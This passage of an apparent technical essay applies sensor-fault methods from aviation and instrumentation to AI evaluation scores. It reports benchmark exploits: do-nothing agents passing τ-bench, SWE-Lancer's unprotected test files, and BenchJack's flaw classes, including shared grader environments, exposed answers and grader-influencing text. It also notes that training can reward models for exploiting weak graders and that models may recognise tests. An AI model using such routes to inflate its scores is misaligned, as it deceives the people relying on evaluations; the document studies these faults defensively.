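where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises with ability. A computer program then finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best match all the scores together. Models do not need to have taken the same tests, as long as enough tests overlap.

The scale has no natural zero, because adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving an old benchmark called WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, Claude 2.0 has an ability of 1.40 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

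The equation can also be used to estimate ability from each score. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, a score of 73% corresponds to an ability of 2.5 and a score of 95% to about 3.5. An evaluator can then compare the estimate from one test with the estimates from the others.

Suppose a new model's scores on a mathematics test, a science test and a coding test correspond to abilities of 2.0, 2.1 and 3.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. The mathematics and science abilities average 2.05, so the coding ability is 1.45 higher, which is more than the difference between Claude 2.0 and GPT-5. The standard deviation of this difference is 0.2 × √(1 + 1/2), or about 0.245, so the coding ability is about 5.9 standard deviations above the average of the other two, and noise is very unlikely to explain it.

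The prediction for the coding test must exclude the coding score. Measured from the average of all three tests, 2.53, the coding score's excess would appear to be only 0.97. The odd score also distorts the predictions for the other tests. The science and coding tests average 2.8, which makes the mathematics score look 0.8 too low, or 3.3 standard deviations. A tester who checked only the mathematics test might wrongly flag it. The coding test is the most likely to be faulty because its residual is the largest.

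If all three readings rise by 1, to 3.0, 3.1 and 4.5, the coding test is still 1.45 above the average of the other two, and the residual is unchanged. H is again a column of ones, so an equal rise in all the readings has the form Hc. The model would appear more capable on the scale, whatever had inflated the three scores.

Even the original numbers could mean that the model's ability is 3.5 and that a faulty harness lowered the mathematics and science readings by about 1.45. The faults (0, 0, 1.45) and (−1.45, −1.45, 0) differ by the same amount in every entry, so they give the same residual. Blaming the coding test assumes that one faulty test is more likely than two. That assumption is weak if the mathematics and science tests ran on the same harness.

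For simplicity, the example also gives every test the same uncertainty. On the benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 2, an error of 2 percentage points changes the ability reading by 0.04 near a score of 50%, but by 0.27 between 95% and 97%. Very high and very low scores therefore need much wider thresholds.

### How accurate the predictions are

A fault is detectable only if it is larger than the normal errors of the predictions. The scale that Ho and colleagues fitted has a root-mean-square error of about 10 percentage points, so a threshold of two standard deviations would be about 20 points.

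Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, made more detailed predictions for 84 models and 133 benchmarks, using scores for only 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Their method, BenchPress, describes each model with two numbers in addition to its average level. When they hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest, the median error was 4.6 points. They wanted to save the cost of running tests, but an evaluator could run the test anyway and check the score against the prediction.

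If the errors followed a normal distribution, a median error of 4.6 points would imply a standard deviation of about 6.8, and a threshold of three standard deviations would be about 20 points. The real distribution has more large errors than a normal one, so this threshold would produce more false alarms than a normal distribution predicts. The check might just catch the 20 points that o4-mini lost to missing grades on the HAL leaderboard. It would almost certainly miss the 8 points that Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost to the same fault, or the 6-point difference between the strictest memory limit and no limit in Anthropic's experiment.

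Predictions are more accurate when many models have taken the test, when another test closely tracks it, and when the data include recent models with similar scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained a small program to estimate the reliability of each prediction in advance. Among the fifth of predictions it rated most reliable, the median error was only 1.83 points. If the errors were normally distributed, this would allow a threshold of about 8 points. An evaluator can therefore set a tighter threshold where the prediction is more reliable, as with adaptive thresholds in engineering.

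Scores are harder to predict for newly released models. For 27 of them, the researchers predicted each model's scores using only data from before its release and a few of its own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. These figures somewhat understate the prediction error because they count each known score as an error of zero.

Having too few scores for comparison can also cause a false alarm. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, a 2026 paper on another prediction method, describes a score 15 standard deviations above its benchmark's mean, but the comparison data contained only two scores for that benchmark. Two scores can be close together by chance, which makes the standard deviation tiny and puts almost any third score many standard deviations from the mean.

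The scores of the most capable models often matter most, but there are few similar models to compare them with. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, April 2026) used an ability scale to predict the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model. The evaluation organisation METR defines a model's time horizon as how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. The preferred estimate was about 16 hours. Six different curves fitted to the same 19 older models gave estimates from 7.7 to 27.1 hours, so a measurement anywhere in that range would have been hard to identify as faulty.

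A prediction is also useless for checking a published score if the predictor has memorized that score, because the prediction will repeat any mistake in it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used the language model GPT-5.5 to predict scores from those of similar models. Its median error was 3.5 points when it was given the names of the models and benchmarks and 4.7 when it was not. The researchers suggest that it may have partly relied on memorized leaderboard scores.

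### Faults that the scale absorbs

A faulty test can fit the scale perfectly. Suppose a grader has always rejected some kind of correct answer, and this lowers every model's ability reading by the same amount. The fitting program has no independent measure of the test's difficulty, so it fits the lower readings by raising its estimate of that difficulty. Predictions for new models then include the grader's mistake. In the notation of the parity equation, the difficulty is one more unknown in x, and the grader's fault has the form Hc. Zeng and Papailiopoulos likewise note that their method accurately predicts the scores of a badly constructed benchmark.

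The pattern of residuals across models and tests can narrow down the fault. If one test's grader breaks after the scale has been fitted, every new model will score oddly on that test. If only one model scores oddly on one test, the cause is probably specific to that run or model. But if all of one model's scores are too high by the same amount on the ability scale, the fit will give that model a higher ability estimate and leave no residual. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) points out that methods that fill in missing benchmark scores discard the results on individual questions, where some of these faults would be easier to find.

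Developers' own reports could cause such a shift. Donahue cites earlier research that compared 180 pairs of scores and found that developers reported results 1.13 percentage points higher, on average, than outside testers did. If all of a developer's scores are slightly too high, comparing them with one another will not reveal the error. Donahue also built ability scales from developers' scores and from outsiders' scores, and found a consistent gap of 6 to 11 points between them. On that scale, GPT-4 has about 85 points and Claude Opus 4.6 has 177. The gap could reflect generous reporting, but it may also arise because the two scales use different tests.

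Ho and colleagues looked for a shift of this kind by comparing tests that developers might have optimised for with ones they probably had not. They counted a benchmark in the first group, the popular ones, if at least one of eight major developers had ever published a score on it. They then estimated the models' abilities separately from 9 popular benchmarks and 10 less popular ones, all from 2024 or later. The estimates from the popular benchmarks were 0.12 units higher on average. The leading models had been improving by about 0.55 units a year, so this difference is roughly a fifth of a year's progress.

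To see whether chance could explain the difference, they repeatedly divided the benchmarks at random. The random divisions often produced a difference as large, with an average p-value of 0.22, so the test found no clear evidence of widespread optimisation for benchmarks. But the test used only 19 benchmarks and averaged over many models, so it could easily have missed one heavily optimised model.

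### Real advances that look like faults

A model may score higher than predicted because it has really improved at one kind of task. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on the coding test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The researchers consider this weak evidence that Anthropic focused more on code, and Google DeepMind on tasks that combine text and images. An evaluator who treated every large residual as a fault would have rejected scores that may have been valid.

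The objection is stronger for AI than for aircraft. Ground speed has to equal airspeed plus wind, but nothing requires mathematics and coding scores to rise together. They have usually risen together because newer and larger models were better at most things. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, studied a public leaderboard with 12 benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores. Release date explained about half of the variation in that factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that common methods do not separate a model's size well enough from its capabilities. A small model trained intensively on mathematics could break the old pattern even if its evaluations were working correctly.

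One response is to describe each model with more than one number, or factor. If a second factor measures coding ability, a model could be strong on every coding test without being flagged. Zhu found that three factors predicted scores on a benchmark left out of the analysis slightly better than one factor did, but the advantage disappeared with a different family of prediction methods.

However, each added number can make more faults look like ability. If coding has its own number, a fault that inflates all the coding scores looks like skill at coding. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that their second factor mainly separates different subjects, and they cite work relating it to how much a model trained on the kind of task being tested. Including that factor reduces false alarms about specialised models, but it could hide the effect of preparing for particular tests.

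Further tests can often distinguish an advance from a fault. *ConStat*, a method for finding inflated scores by Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), compares a model's scores on a benchmark and a similar reference test, using other models to account for differences in difficulty. For example, a model that ranks in the middle on the reference test should rank near the middle on the benchmark. In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference test, so its expected benchmark score is 37%. It actually scores 72%, a residual of 35 points.

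The choice of reference test helps explain the residual. If a model does well on the original questions but not on reworded versions, it has probably memorised the wording. If it also does well on reworded versions but not on new questions of the same type, it has learned those particular questions. A gap that appears only against a different benchmark for the same skill is harder to interpret, because even small differences between benchmarks can affect scores. A real advance should carry over to reworded and new questions, and usually to other tests of the skill. If other models' scores on the original are inflated too, the expected score rises, and Dekoninck and colleagues note that their test becomes less likely to flag a problem.

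But if the same lenient grader marks both the old and new questions, the high score will carry over and look like a real improvement, so the evaluator also needs to change the grader and the harness.

The model's answers can provide more direct evidence. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) examined speech-to-text systems. Many of the best performers on two public benchmarks tended to reproduce the benchmark's transcript even when the audio contradicted it, which better speech recognition cannot explain.

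Sometimes the measurement is too uncertain to make looking for the cause of a mismatch worthwhile. Donahue's curve predicted a time horizon of about 9 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, while METR had measured about 12. Donahue suggests that Anthropic may have optimised the model for long independent tasks. But METR's uncertainty range ran from about 5 to 66 hours, so chance could account for the difference. The curve was also fitted partly to the Opus 4.6 result, which pulled the prediction towards the measurement. A more precise measurement, compared with the prediction of a curve fitted without the Opus 4.6 result, would show whether there was a difference to explain.

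## Air France 447 and three other accidents with faulty sensors

Air France 447, an Airbus A330, had both kinds of check described so far. Its computers compared three airspeeds with one another and compared each new value with the previous one. On 1 June 2009, over the Atlantic between Rio de Janeiro and Paris, ice crystals blocked the aircraft's pitot probes. The checks detected the false readings within about two seconds. Less than four and a half minutes later, the aircraft hit the sea, and all 228 people on board died.

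### How the A330 chose an airspeed

Each of the A330's three pitot probes supplies a separate computer that calculates the airspeed. The flight control computers, which convert the pilots' stick movements into movements of the control surfaces, then settle on one value. BEA gives their rules:

1. Normally, they use the median of the three speeds.
2. If one speed differs too much from the other two, they reject it and use the average of the remaining two.
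3. If those two then differ too much from each other, they reject both.
4. Separately, they react if the chosen speed falls by more than 30 knots in one second.

Suppose the three speeds are 274, 275 and 276 knots. The computers use 275. If ice lowers the third speed to 150, they reject it and use 274.5, the average of the other two. If the second speed later falls to 200, they reject both remaining speeds.

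Rules 3 and 4 each switch the controls from "normal law" to "alternate 2 law", which protects the aircraft less and, most importantly, doesn't prevent a stall. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when the angle at which it meets the air (the angle of attack) is too steep. In normal law, the computers keep this angle below the stall limit even if a pilot pulls the stick all the way back, but in alternate 2 law they only sound a warning.

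On Air France 447, the speeds from two probes fell at almost the same time. The median fell with them, and the fourth rule switched the controls to alternate law. The autopilot disconnected at the same moment. It runs on different computers, which compare the speeds separately and need at least two valid ones.

### From a lost airspeed to a stall

The captain was resting, so two co-pilots were in the cockpit. The times below count from the moment the autopilot disconnected.

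| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | One co-pilot takes manual control |
| 11 s | The other says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 s | The left airspeed display is correct again, at 223 knots |
| 46 s | A continuous stall warning begins |
| About 1 min | All three displayed speeds agree again, at 185 knots |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns, and seconds later the stall warning stops |
| About 2 min 10 s | The pilot lowers the nose, and the stall warning starts again |
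| 4 min 23 s | The recording ends |

The pilot at the controls raised the nose from about 2.5 to 11 degrees in ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute. At that height the engines could not sustain such a climb, so the aircraft lost speed and stalled. BEA attributes the first pull on the stick to surprise, but could not establish why the pilot kept pulling. BEA's simulation suggests that, without pilot input, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left with little change in height.

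Both co-pilots noticed that the airspeed was wrong, but neither called for the procedure written for that fault. In that procedure, the crew turns off the automatic systems and sets the nose angle and engine thrust from a table. If the aircraft's weight and altitude are known, the right settings keep it in level flight, so the pilots don't need an airspeed reading. This is a form of analytical redundancy that uses a printed table instead of a computer.

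The messages on the cockpit screen made the connection harder to see. Several computers had detected that the speeds were inconsistent, but their messages listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the change of control law. One message gave a maximum speed without a minimum, which may have suggested that the danger was flying too fast. The co-pilots had practised the procedure in a simulator within the previous six months, but that was a rehearsed exercise set shortly after take-off, with the controls in normal law and no warnings. At 35,000 feet they faced a stream of messages and alarms.

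The flight director may also have misled the crew. It draws two bars on the main screen to show where to point the nose. The bars disappear when the computers have fewer than two valid speeds and return automatically when two speeds agree again. They returned four seconds before the continuous stall warning, directing a climb of 1,400 feet per minute, although the only way to recover was to descend. BEA thinks the pilot may have followed the bars, and that their return may have made them seem more trustworthy.

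### Why the stall warning went silent

The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. It stopped when the aircraft was deep in the stall, falling at about 10,000 feet per minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees.

The sensors that measure the angle of attack need enough airflow to give a valid reading. To prevent false alarms, the designers made the computers treat the angles as invalid whenever all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots. Without a valid angle, there is no stall warning. By this time the ice had cleared, and the stall itself had brought the measured speeds that low.

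The warning therefore gave the crew the opposite of the information they needed. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measured speeds rose above 60 knots and the warning came back. At least twice after that, the pilot pulled the nose up after the warning sounded, and the warning stopped. Someone who judged each action by the warning would have concluded that pulling up helped.

Ice had already cut the warning short in another way, by making all three Mach readings falsely low. The angle that triggers the warning depends on the Mach number, because a wing stalls at a smaller angle at high speed. The false readings raised the threshold to about 10 degrees, well above the aircraft's actual angle, so a warning that should have lasted about 2.5 seconds stopped after 0.4. When the second co-pilot heard these first short warnings, he asked what the sound was.

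The 60-knot rule did not cause the stall, and the BEA thinks it was probably too late to recover by the time the long warning stopped. The rule mainly affected the captain, who entered the cockpit just before the long warning stopped and had to work out what was happening while the stall warning kept starting and stopping. The BEA asked the European aviation regulator, EASA, to have the rule reviewed.

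### The crews who had the same fault before

The fault was well known. BEA studied 13 earlier cases in which A330s or the similar A340s had lost reliable airspeed in cruise. The autopilot disconnected every time, and the stall warning sounded in nine cases. Four crews did not recognise the problem as unreliable airspeed, and the investigators found no sign that any of the 13 had used the procedure for it. All of the aircraft stayed under control, and the longest loss of reliable airspeed lasted three minutes and twenty seconds.

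Airbus knew of 16 such incidents between February 2005 and March 2009, including nine in 2008, a rise it could not explain. It found that the systems had worked as designed each time, and it rated the failure as "major", the second lowest of four severity levels. With that rating, Airbus did not have to report each case to EASA. EASA reviewed the incidents with Airbus and in March 2009 decided not to require new probes.

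Air France received nine reports from its crews between May 2008 and March 2009 and repeatedly asked Airbus for a solution. In autumn 2008 Airbus replied that a newer probe was unlikely to do better in ice crystals. In April 2009, after tests by the manufacturer, Airbus said the newer probe did seem significantly better. Air France decided to fit it to all of its A330s and A340s, and on 19 May it marked the problem as closed because of that decision. The first new probes arrived on 26 May, and engineers modified the first aircraft on 30 May. The aircraft that crashed two days later still had the old probes. The airline finished replacing them across the fleet by 11 June.

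The old probes had passed tests stricter than the law required. But the official icing standard covered only altitudes up to 30,000 feet and temperatures down to −40 °C. The 13 incidents happened between 34,000 and 39,000 feet, 12 of them in air colder than −40 °C, so the tests were a poor guide to how the probes would behave where airlines used them.

The harmless endings of the earlier incidents also made the fault look less dangerous than it was. The "major" rating assumed that airlines would train crews in the procedure. If crews were not using it, the safe outcomes were not evidence that it worked. Even if the 13 cases had been a random sample, zero losses of control would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a risk of up to about 21% per incident. The sample was not random, because the investigators could study only cases with enough recorded data.

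Crew reports were also incomplete. After the accident, Air France searched its recorded flight data and found six more incidents for which it had never received a safety report.

### The court cases

In 2023 a French lower court acquitted Air France and Airbus, finding that they had made mistakes but that nobody had proved the mistakes caused the crash. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter, holding them "solely and entirely responsible" (AFP, *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash*, 2026). The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said that the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted, and that the crash could have been avoided if each company had fully understood how serious the failure was.

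Airbus and Air France each received the maximum fine of €225,000. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reports that both said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court, so the conviction may not be final. A lawyer for the families has not ruled out another full trial if that court finds fault with the verdict.

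Insurance Journal also describes a wide gap between the ruling and an accident report that concentrated on the pilots. The two had different purposes, since BEA does not assign blame. Its report does give the pilots' actions as the immediate sequence of events, but it attributes them partly to the lack of high-altitude training, the missing airspeed message and the failure to learn from earlier incidents.

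### XL Airways Germany 888T

On 27 November 2008, six months before the Air France accident, an Airbus A320 took off from Perpignan in southern France for a check flight at the end of its lease to XL Airways Germany. According to the French investigators' report, ground staff had rinsed the aircraft three days earlier without covering its three angle-of-attack sensors. Water entered two of them, froze at altitude and held both at almost the same angle. The third sensor was still correct, but the aircraft's computers rejected its readings because they disagreed with the other two.

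The crew received no warning of the fault. They deliberately slowed down at low altitude to check that the computers would protect the aircraft from a stall. The protection did not work because it relied on the frozen sensors, which still showed a safe angle. A separate stall warning sounded, but the crew lost control during the recovery, and all seven people on board died.

Comparing the sensors with the airspeed could have exposed the two frozen ones, whereas comparing the sensors with one another could not. In level flight, an aircraft that slows down has to raise its angle of attack to keep the same lift. The two sensors showed a constant angle while the speed fell, so they were almost certainly wrong even though they agreed with each other.

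Another weakness of the crew's check was that they depended on the safeguard while testing it. At a greater height, they would have had more room to recover when it failed.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had the opposite problem, because the software that caused its two accidents did not compare sensors. Boeing had added this software, called MCAS, to push the nose down when the angle of attack seemed too high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

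On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the sensor in use read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesian investigators traced the error to a replacement sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, the left sensor jumped to about 75 degrees while the right one showed about 15. In both cases MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew lost control. The two accidents killed 346 people.

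Comparing the aircraft's two sensors would have detected either fault, and detection would have been enough, because the aircraft could fly safely without MCAS. Boeing's redesigned software makes this comparison and switches MCAS off if the sensors differ by 5.5 degrees or more.

The cockpit was also supposed to show an alert when the sensors disagreed. The alert did not work on most of the aircraft because the software had tied it to an optional display that most airlines had not bought. Boeing discovered this in 2017 and planned to correct it in a later software update.

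The same sensor fault had set off MCAS on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, and the crew stopped it by cutting power to the motor that moved the tail. Their written report left out that step and the stall warning that had shaken the control column throughout the flight. Engineers cleared the aircraft to fly, and it crashed the next morning.

### What carries over to AI evaluations

**Responding to a fault.** On Air France 447, automatic detection took about two seconds and the co-pilots named the fault 11 seconds later, but the response was still wrong. Evaluators can hold back a score for a week while they investigate, so surprise is a smaller problem for them than unclear messages. If a monitoring tool shows only that a score is 20 points below the prediction, the evaluator has to guess why. A tool that adds "the grader ran on 51% of attempts", as on the HAL leaderboard, points to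 the fault. Notices also have to appear where people will see them. The switch from Claude Fable 5 to another model appeared only in a separate log entry, which made it almost as easy to miss as if there had been no notice.

A fallback also helps. The table of nose angles and thrusts gave pilots something safe to do before they understood the fault. Evaluators can similarly decide before a test what to publish if a check fails. They could mark the affected results as a lower bound, as the HAL maintainers did. A developer using the score to judge whether a model is dangerous would need a different fallback, such as keeping the stricter safeguards until a new test is ready.

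The flight director's bars returned as soon as two airspeed readings agreed. In two of the 13 earlier incidents, crews re-engaged the autopilot when two readings agreed but were both wrong. EASA later told crews to wait until the readings had been consistent with the flight for 30 seconds. Similarly, an evaluation system that hides a score after a failed check should not restore it just because two reruns match. If nobody has found the cause of the failure, it may be affecting both reruns.

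Almost the same failure as in the XL Airways accident can happen with AI graders. Suppose three graders mark 100 answers, and two of them use the same software library, which misreads fractions. If 20 of the answers are correct fractions, those two graders reject all 20 and outvote the third, which then disagrees with the majority on 20% of the answers. A system that automatically drops the grader with the most disagreements would remove the only one that reads fractions correctly.

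The frozen sensors were separate devices, but they failed for the same reason, a rinse three days earlier. An evaluator therefore needs to ask which events could have affected several supposedly independent parts at once, such as a recent software update or an edit to a shared task file. It also helps to read some of the disputed answers before discarding the odd one out. In this example, a handful of fractions would be enough.

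The 737 MAX crashes show the danger of relying on one sensor when a second is available. Many evaluators already have a second source to check a score against, in their raw logs or on an official leaderboard. Checking it matters most when software acts on the score without human review, for example by choosing which version of a model to release.

It is easy to make the same design mistake in a harness, by building an alarm that depends on the thing it monitors. Suppose an alarm goes off when more than 5% of graded attempts contain an error. In a run of 100 attempts, 30 crash before grading, and 2 of the other 70 contain errors. The alarm doesn't go off, because the error rate among graded attempts is only 2.9%. Counting the crashes, the true rate is 32%. The alarm also covers fewer attempts as more of them crash.

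Repairing part of this fault could make things look worse, as lowering the nose did. If an engineer changes the harness so that crashed attempts reach the grader with their error messages, the reported rate jumps from 2.9% to 32% and sets off the alarm. Someone watching only the alarm might undo the repair. A better alarm counts the attempts that should have produced a grade and treats every missing grade as a problem.

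Air France closed its file on the faulty probes when it decided to buy new ones, although every aircraft still had the old ones. A team that maintains a test makes the same mistake if it closes a bug report once it has written the fix, while published scores still come from the faulty version. The report should stay open until someone has recomputed or withdrawn those scores.

The earlier incidents also show why a safety argument needs evidence about what people actually do. A developer who argues that staff would notice cheating when they read the transcripts should find out how many transcripts anyone reads. A year without a reported case means little if nobody has been looking. Air France found its six unreported incidents by searching recordings it already had, and evaluators can search old transcripts the same way.

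### Where the comparison fails

Ice blocks whichever probe it happens to enter, regardless of which readings the computers trust. But developers train AI models to score well, and training can reward a model for exploiting a weak grader. Some models can also recognise that they are being tested. Faults of this kind tend to appear where the checks are weakest, so sensor failure rates, which assume random causes, may greatly underestimate how often they occur.

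The probes also recovered by themselves. The longest false reading on Air France 447 lasted about a minute, so a crew could keep the aircraft level and wait. But a wrong answer key stays wrong until someone corrects it, and answers that have entered a model's training data stay there. An evaluator who waited and measured again would get the same false score.

Pilots had other ways to detect a false reading. The Air France crew could see the nose angle, thrust and height, which are much more closely related to airspeed than one test score is to another. A false test score also does not reliably lead to an event as obvious as a crash. If a test understates a dangerous ability, people may not discover the error until someone uses the ability, and they may never discover an overstated score.

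People study these four flights because they ended in disaster. They show that a vote can reject the correct sensor and that an alarm can stop when it is most needed, but four accidents cannot show how often such failures happen. The 13 earlier crews faced much the same fault as the crew of Air France 447, and all of them landed.

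## Known answers, reference runs and control charts

Voting and prediction both compare one uncertain reading with another, so they can miss a fault that shifts all the readings together. An input with a known value can reveal such a fault. For example, a thermometer in melting ice should show 0 °C, whatever other thermometers show. Evaluators don't know any AI model's true ability, but they do know what a few other inputs should score. An agent that does nothing should score zero, and the test makers' own solutions should all pass.

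### Zero and full scale

Suppose a monitor in a factory chimney measures opacity, the percentage of light that the smoke blocks. If the true value is X, it shows

reading = 0.9 × X + 2

The monitor has both a wrong gain and a bias. If an engineer checks it with a filter that blocks 20% of the light, the two errors cancel and it reads 20%. With no filter it reads 2%, and with a filter that blocks 80% it reads 74%. The readings with no filter and with the 80% filter are enough to work out both errors.

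US federal regulations (eCFR) require operators of opacity monitors to check the zero and a high value at least once a day. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) has a similar rule for monitors of pollutant concentrations. A pollutant monitor is out of control if its zero or high-value check is off by more than twice the permitted drift for five days in a row. According to a copy of the rule on CustomsMobile, it is also out of control if a single check is off by more than four times the permitted drift.

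Some of these monitors correct their own readings. They must also record the uncorrected reading or the size of the correction, because otherwise the corrections could hide a fault that was getting steadily worse.

Medical laboratories use known samples in much the same way. The Wadsworth Center (2021), New York State's public health laboratory, explains that federal rules normally require a laboratory to test two control materials of different concentrations on each day that it tests patients' samples. For a yes-or-no test, the laboratory must normally test a negative and a positive control instead.

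Many electronic instruments have a built-in test that replaces the sensor's signal with a known one. The test covers only the parts that the known signal passes through. A known voltage can show that a thermometer's electronics work, but not that its probe does. Similarly, running a grader on saved answers tests the grader but not the harness.

| Check on an instrument | Counterpart in an evaluation | Expected result |
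|---|---|---|
| Zero input | An agent that does nothing | 0%, or the score for guessing |
| Full-scale input | The test makers' reference solutions | 100% |
| Several standards of known value | Right and wrong answers that people have marked by hand | The grader agrees with the people |
| The same object, measured repeatedly | One fixed model, rerun on a schedule | Its usual score, within the noise |

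### An agent that did nothing

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined ten popular tests of AI agents. In one of them, τ-bench, an agent serves customers of a simulated airline and shop. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-changeable ticket. The agent should refuse, but the grader checks only that the database has stayed the same.

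An agent that returns an empty response also leaves the database unchanged. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. An agent that used GPT-4o scored lower on the airline tasks, at 35%. The empty-response agent also beat o3-mini, according to the written summary of *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* (Kang, 2025), a talk by one of the researchers. In the talk, Kang gives the model as o4-mini-high.

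A working agent can score below the do-nothing agent because it sometimes changes things it should have left alone. This makes the 35% hard to interpret. GPT-4o solved 56% (35/62) of the solvable tasks if all its passes were on those, and none if they were all on impossible tasks.

Grading the final state is useful because, as Anthropic points out, an agent may tell a customer that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. The method fails on impossible tasks, where the right final state is the same as the starting state. The simplest remedy is to report those tasks separately.

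A do-nothing agent is only one kind of zero input, and a test can pass that check but fail another. A few τ-bench tasks accept any response that contains the right text, whatever else it contains, so an agent can pass them without knowing which part is the answer. On a multiple-choice test with four options, the proper zero check is random guessing, which should score 25%. The coding test SWE-Lancer failed to protect its test files, and Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% without solving anything. An agent that returned nothing would probably have scored zero there, so the do-nothing check would have missed the flaw.

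### Reference solutions and hand-marked answers

OSWorld tests whether agents can operate a desktop computer. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of its 46 Chrome browser tasks no longer worked because websites had changed since the test was built. They estimated that this lowered a leading open-source agent's score by 28 percentage points, which is also the largest drop that 13 broken tasks out of 46 could cause. A correct reference solution would have failed on those tasks too, so rerunning the reference solutions every month would have exposed the problem.

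One successful run is weak evidence that a task works. If a reference solution passes only 80% of the time because the environment is unreliable, a single run will miss the problem four times out of five. Ten runs will miss it only about 11% of the time, because all ten would have to pass.

A reference solution also tests only one way of doing a task. Before its 2026 repairs, Terminal-Bench had eight tasks whose resource limits were too tight for at least one valid approach to finish reliably. In some of these tasks that approach was the reference solution, and in others it was a leading model's solution. A team that ran only the reference solutions could have missed the problem in the second group.

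Reference solutions cannot reveal a grader that is too lenient, because they are supposed to pass. To detect one, evaluators need answers they know are wrong. KernelBench asks models to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. Its grader runs each kernel on inputs with random values and compares the outputs with those of a correct program. The inputs always have the same shape and memory layout, so a kernel that would fail on other shapes can still pass.

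Zhu and colleagues re-examined kernels from the company Sakana AI and concluded that KernelBench had overstated the share of correct ones by about 31 percentage points. Kang instead says that 31% of the kernels KernelBench had marked correct were wrong. The two statements are equivalent if KernelBench had passed all the re-examined kernels.

A set of hand-marked answers can measure a grader's mistakes in both directions. Suppose people have marked 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and the grader accepts 95 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. If a model's true success rate is p, its expected score is

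score = 0.95 × p + 0.10 × (1 − p) = 0.10 + 0.85 × p

This has the same form as the chimney monitor's equation, with a bias of 10 points and a gain of 0.85. A model that gets 30% of the tasks right will score 35.5%, and one that gets 90% right will score 86.5%, so the grader shrinks a true gap of 60 points to 51. Its errors cancel at a success rate of about 67%. Reporting only that the grader agreed with people on 92.5% of the answers would hide both the bias and the reduced gain.

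The marked set must be large enough and contain the kinds of mistakes that models make. A grader that rejects all 100 wrong answers in the set could still accept up to about 3% of such answers, at the 95% confidence level. Even a thousand kernels with wrong values would not have exposed KernelBench's problem with shapes.

A suspicious result can reveal a fault when there is no known answer to check against. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack vulnerable websites. In trial runs, agents consistently passed one kind of task, which led the researchers to a shortcut in the test environment. Removing the shortcut lowered success rates by 10%. For another kind of attack, the grader had accepted signs of an attempt as proof of success, which inflated scores by 32.5%. Consistent failure can also be suspicious, because a task that looks easy but that strong agents always fail may be impossible.

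### The Berkeley audits

A do-nothing agent finds only the points that a test gives away by accident. In 2026 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, made the zero check much harder to pass by looking for the highest score an agent could get without doing any of the tasks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the team's agent scored about 100% on six of eight well-known tests, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld.

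The team then automated the search with a program called BenchJack. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes its use on ten agent tests. BenchJack uses a coding agent to map how a test produces its scores, look for flaws and build a working exploit. The exploit must run through the test's official entry point and can use only information and actions available to a model under test.

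BenchJack reported 219 flaws and built a working exploit for each of the ten tests. On nine of them, the exploit earned a nearly perfect score. The table lists the eight classes of flaw and the number of tests in which each was a main cause of the exploit. Some tests had two main causes.

| Class of flaw | What is wrong | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the grader share an environment | 4 |
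| Trust in untrusted output | The grader relies on results that the agent can alter | 4 |
| Exposed answers | The agent can reach the reference answers | 2 |
| Unsafe execution | The grader runs code or data from the agent | 2 |
| Weak text matching | A superficial match counts as a right answer | 1 |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | An agent can meet the criteria without doing the task | 1 |
| Open to instructions | Text in an answer can influence a model grader | 0 |
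| Excessive permissions | The agent has more access than it needs | 0 |

The 219 flaws vary greatly in importance. Most affect either one task or every task in a test, and some could not be exploited on their own. A single flaw can matter more than dozens of mistakes in individual tasks.

After one round of repairs, the original exploits almost entirely stopped working. But when BenchJack searched again, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four tests, all of which already kept the agent well separated from the grader. Three rounds of repair brought that share below 10% on all four, and to zero on OSWorld and the web-browsing test WebArena. On tests where the agent and the grader ran in the same place, patching one route left others open.

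The reliability of a clean result therefore depends on how thorough the search for exploits was. OSWorld's exploitable share was 73% in the first audit and over 90% in the second. The audits also do not show whether any published score came from an exploit. Evaluators have to examine what models did in real runs to find out.

### Rerunning one fixed model

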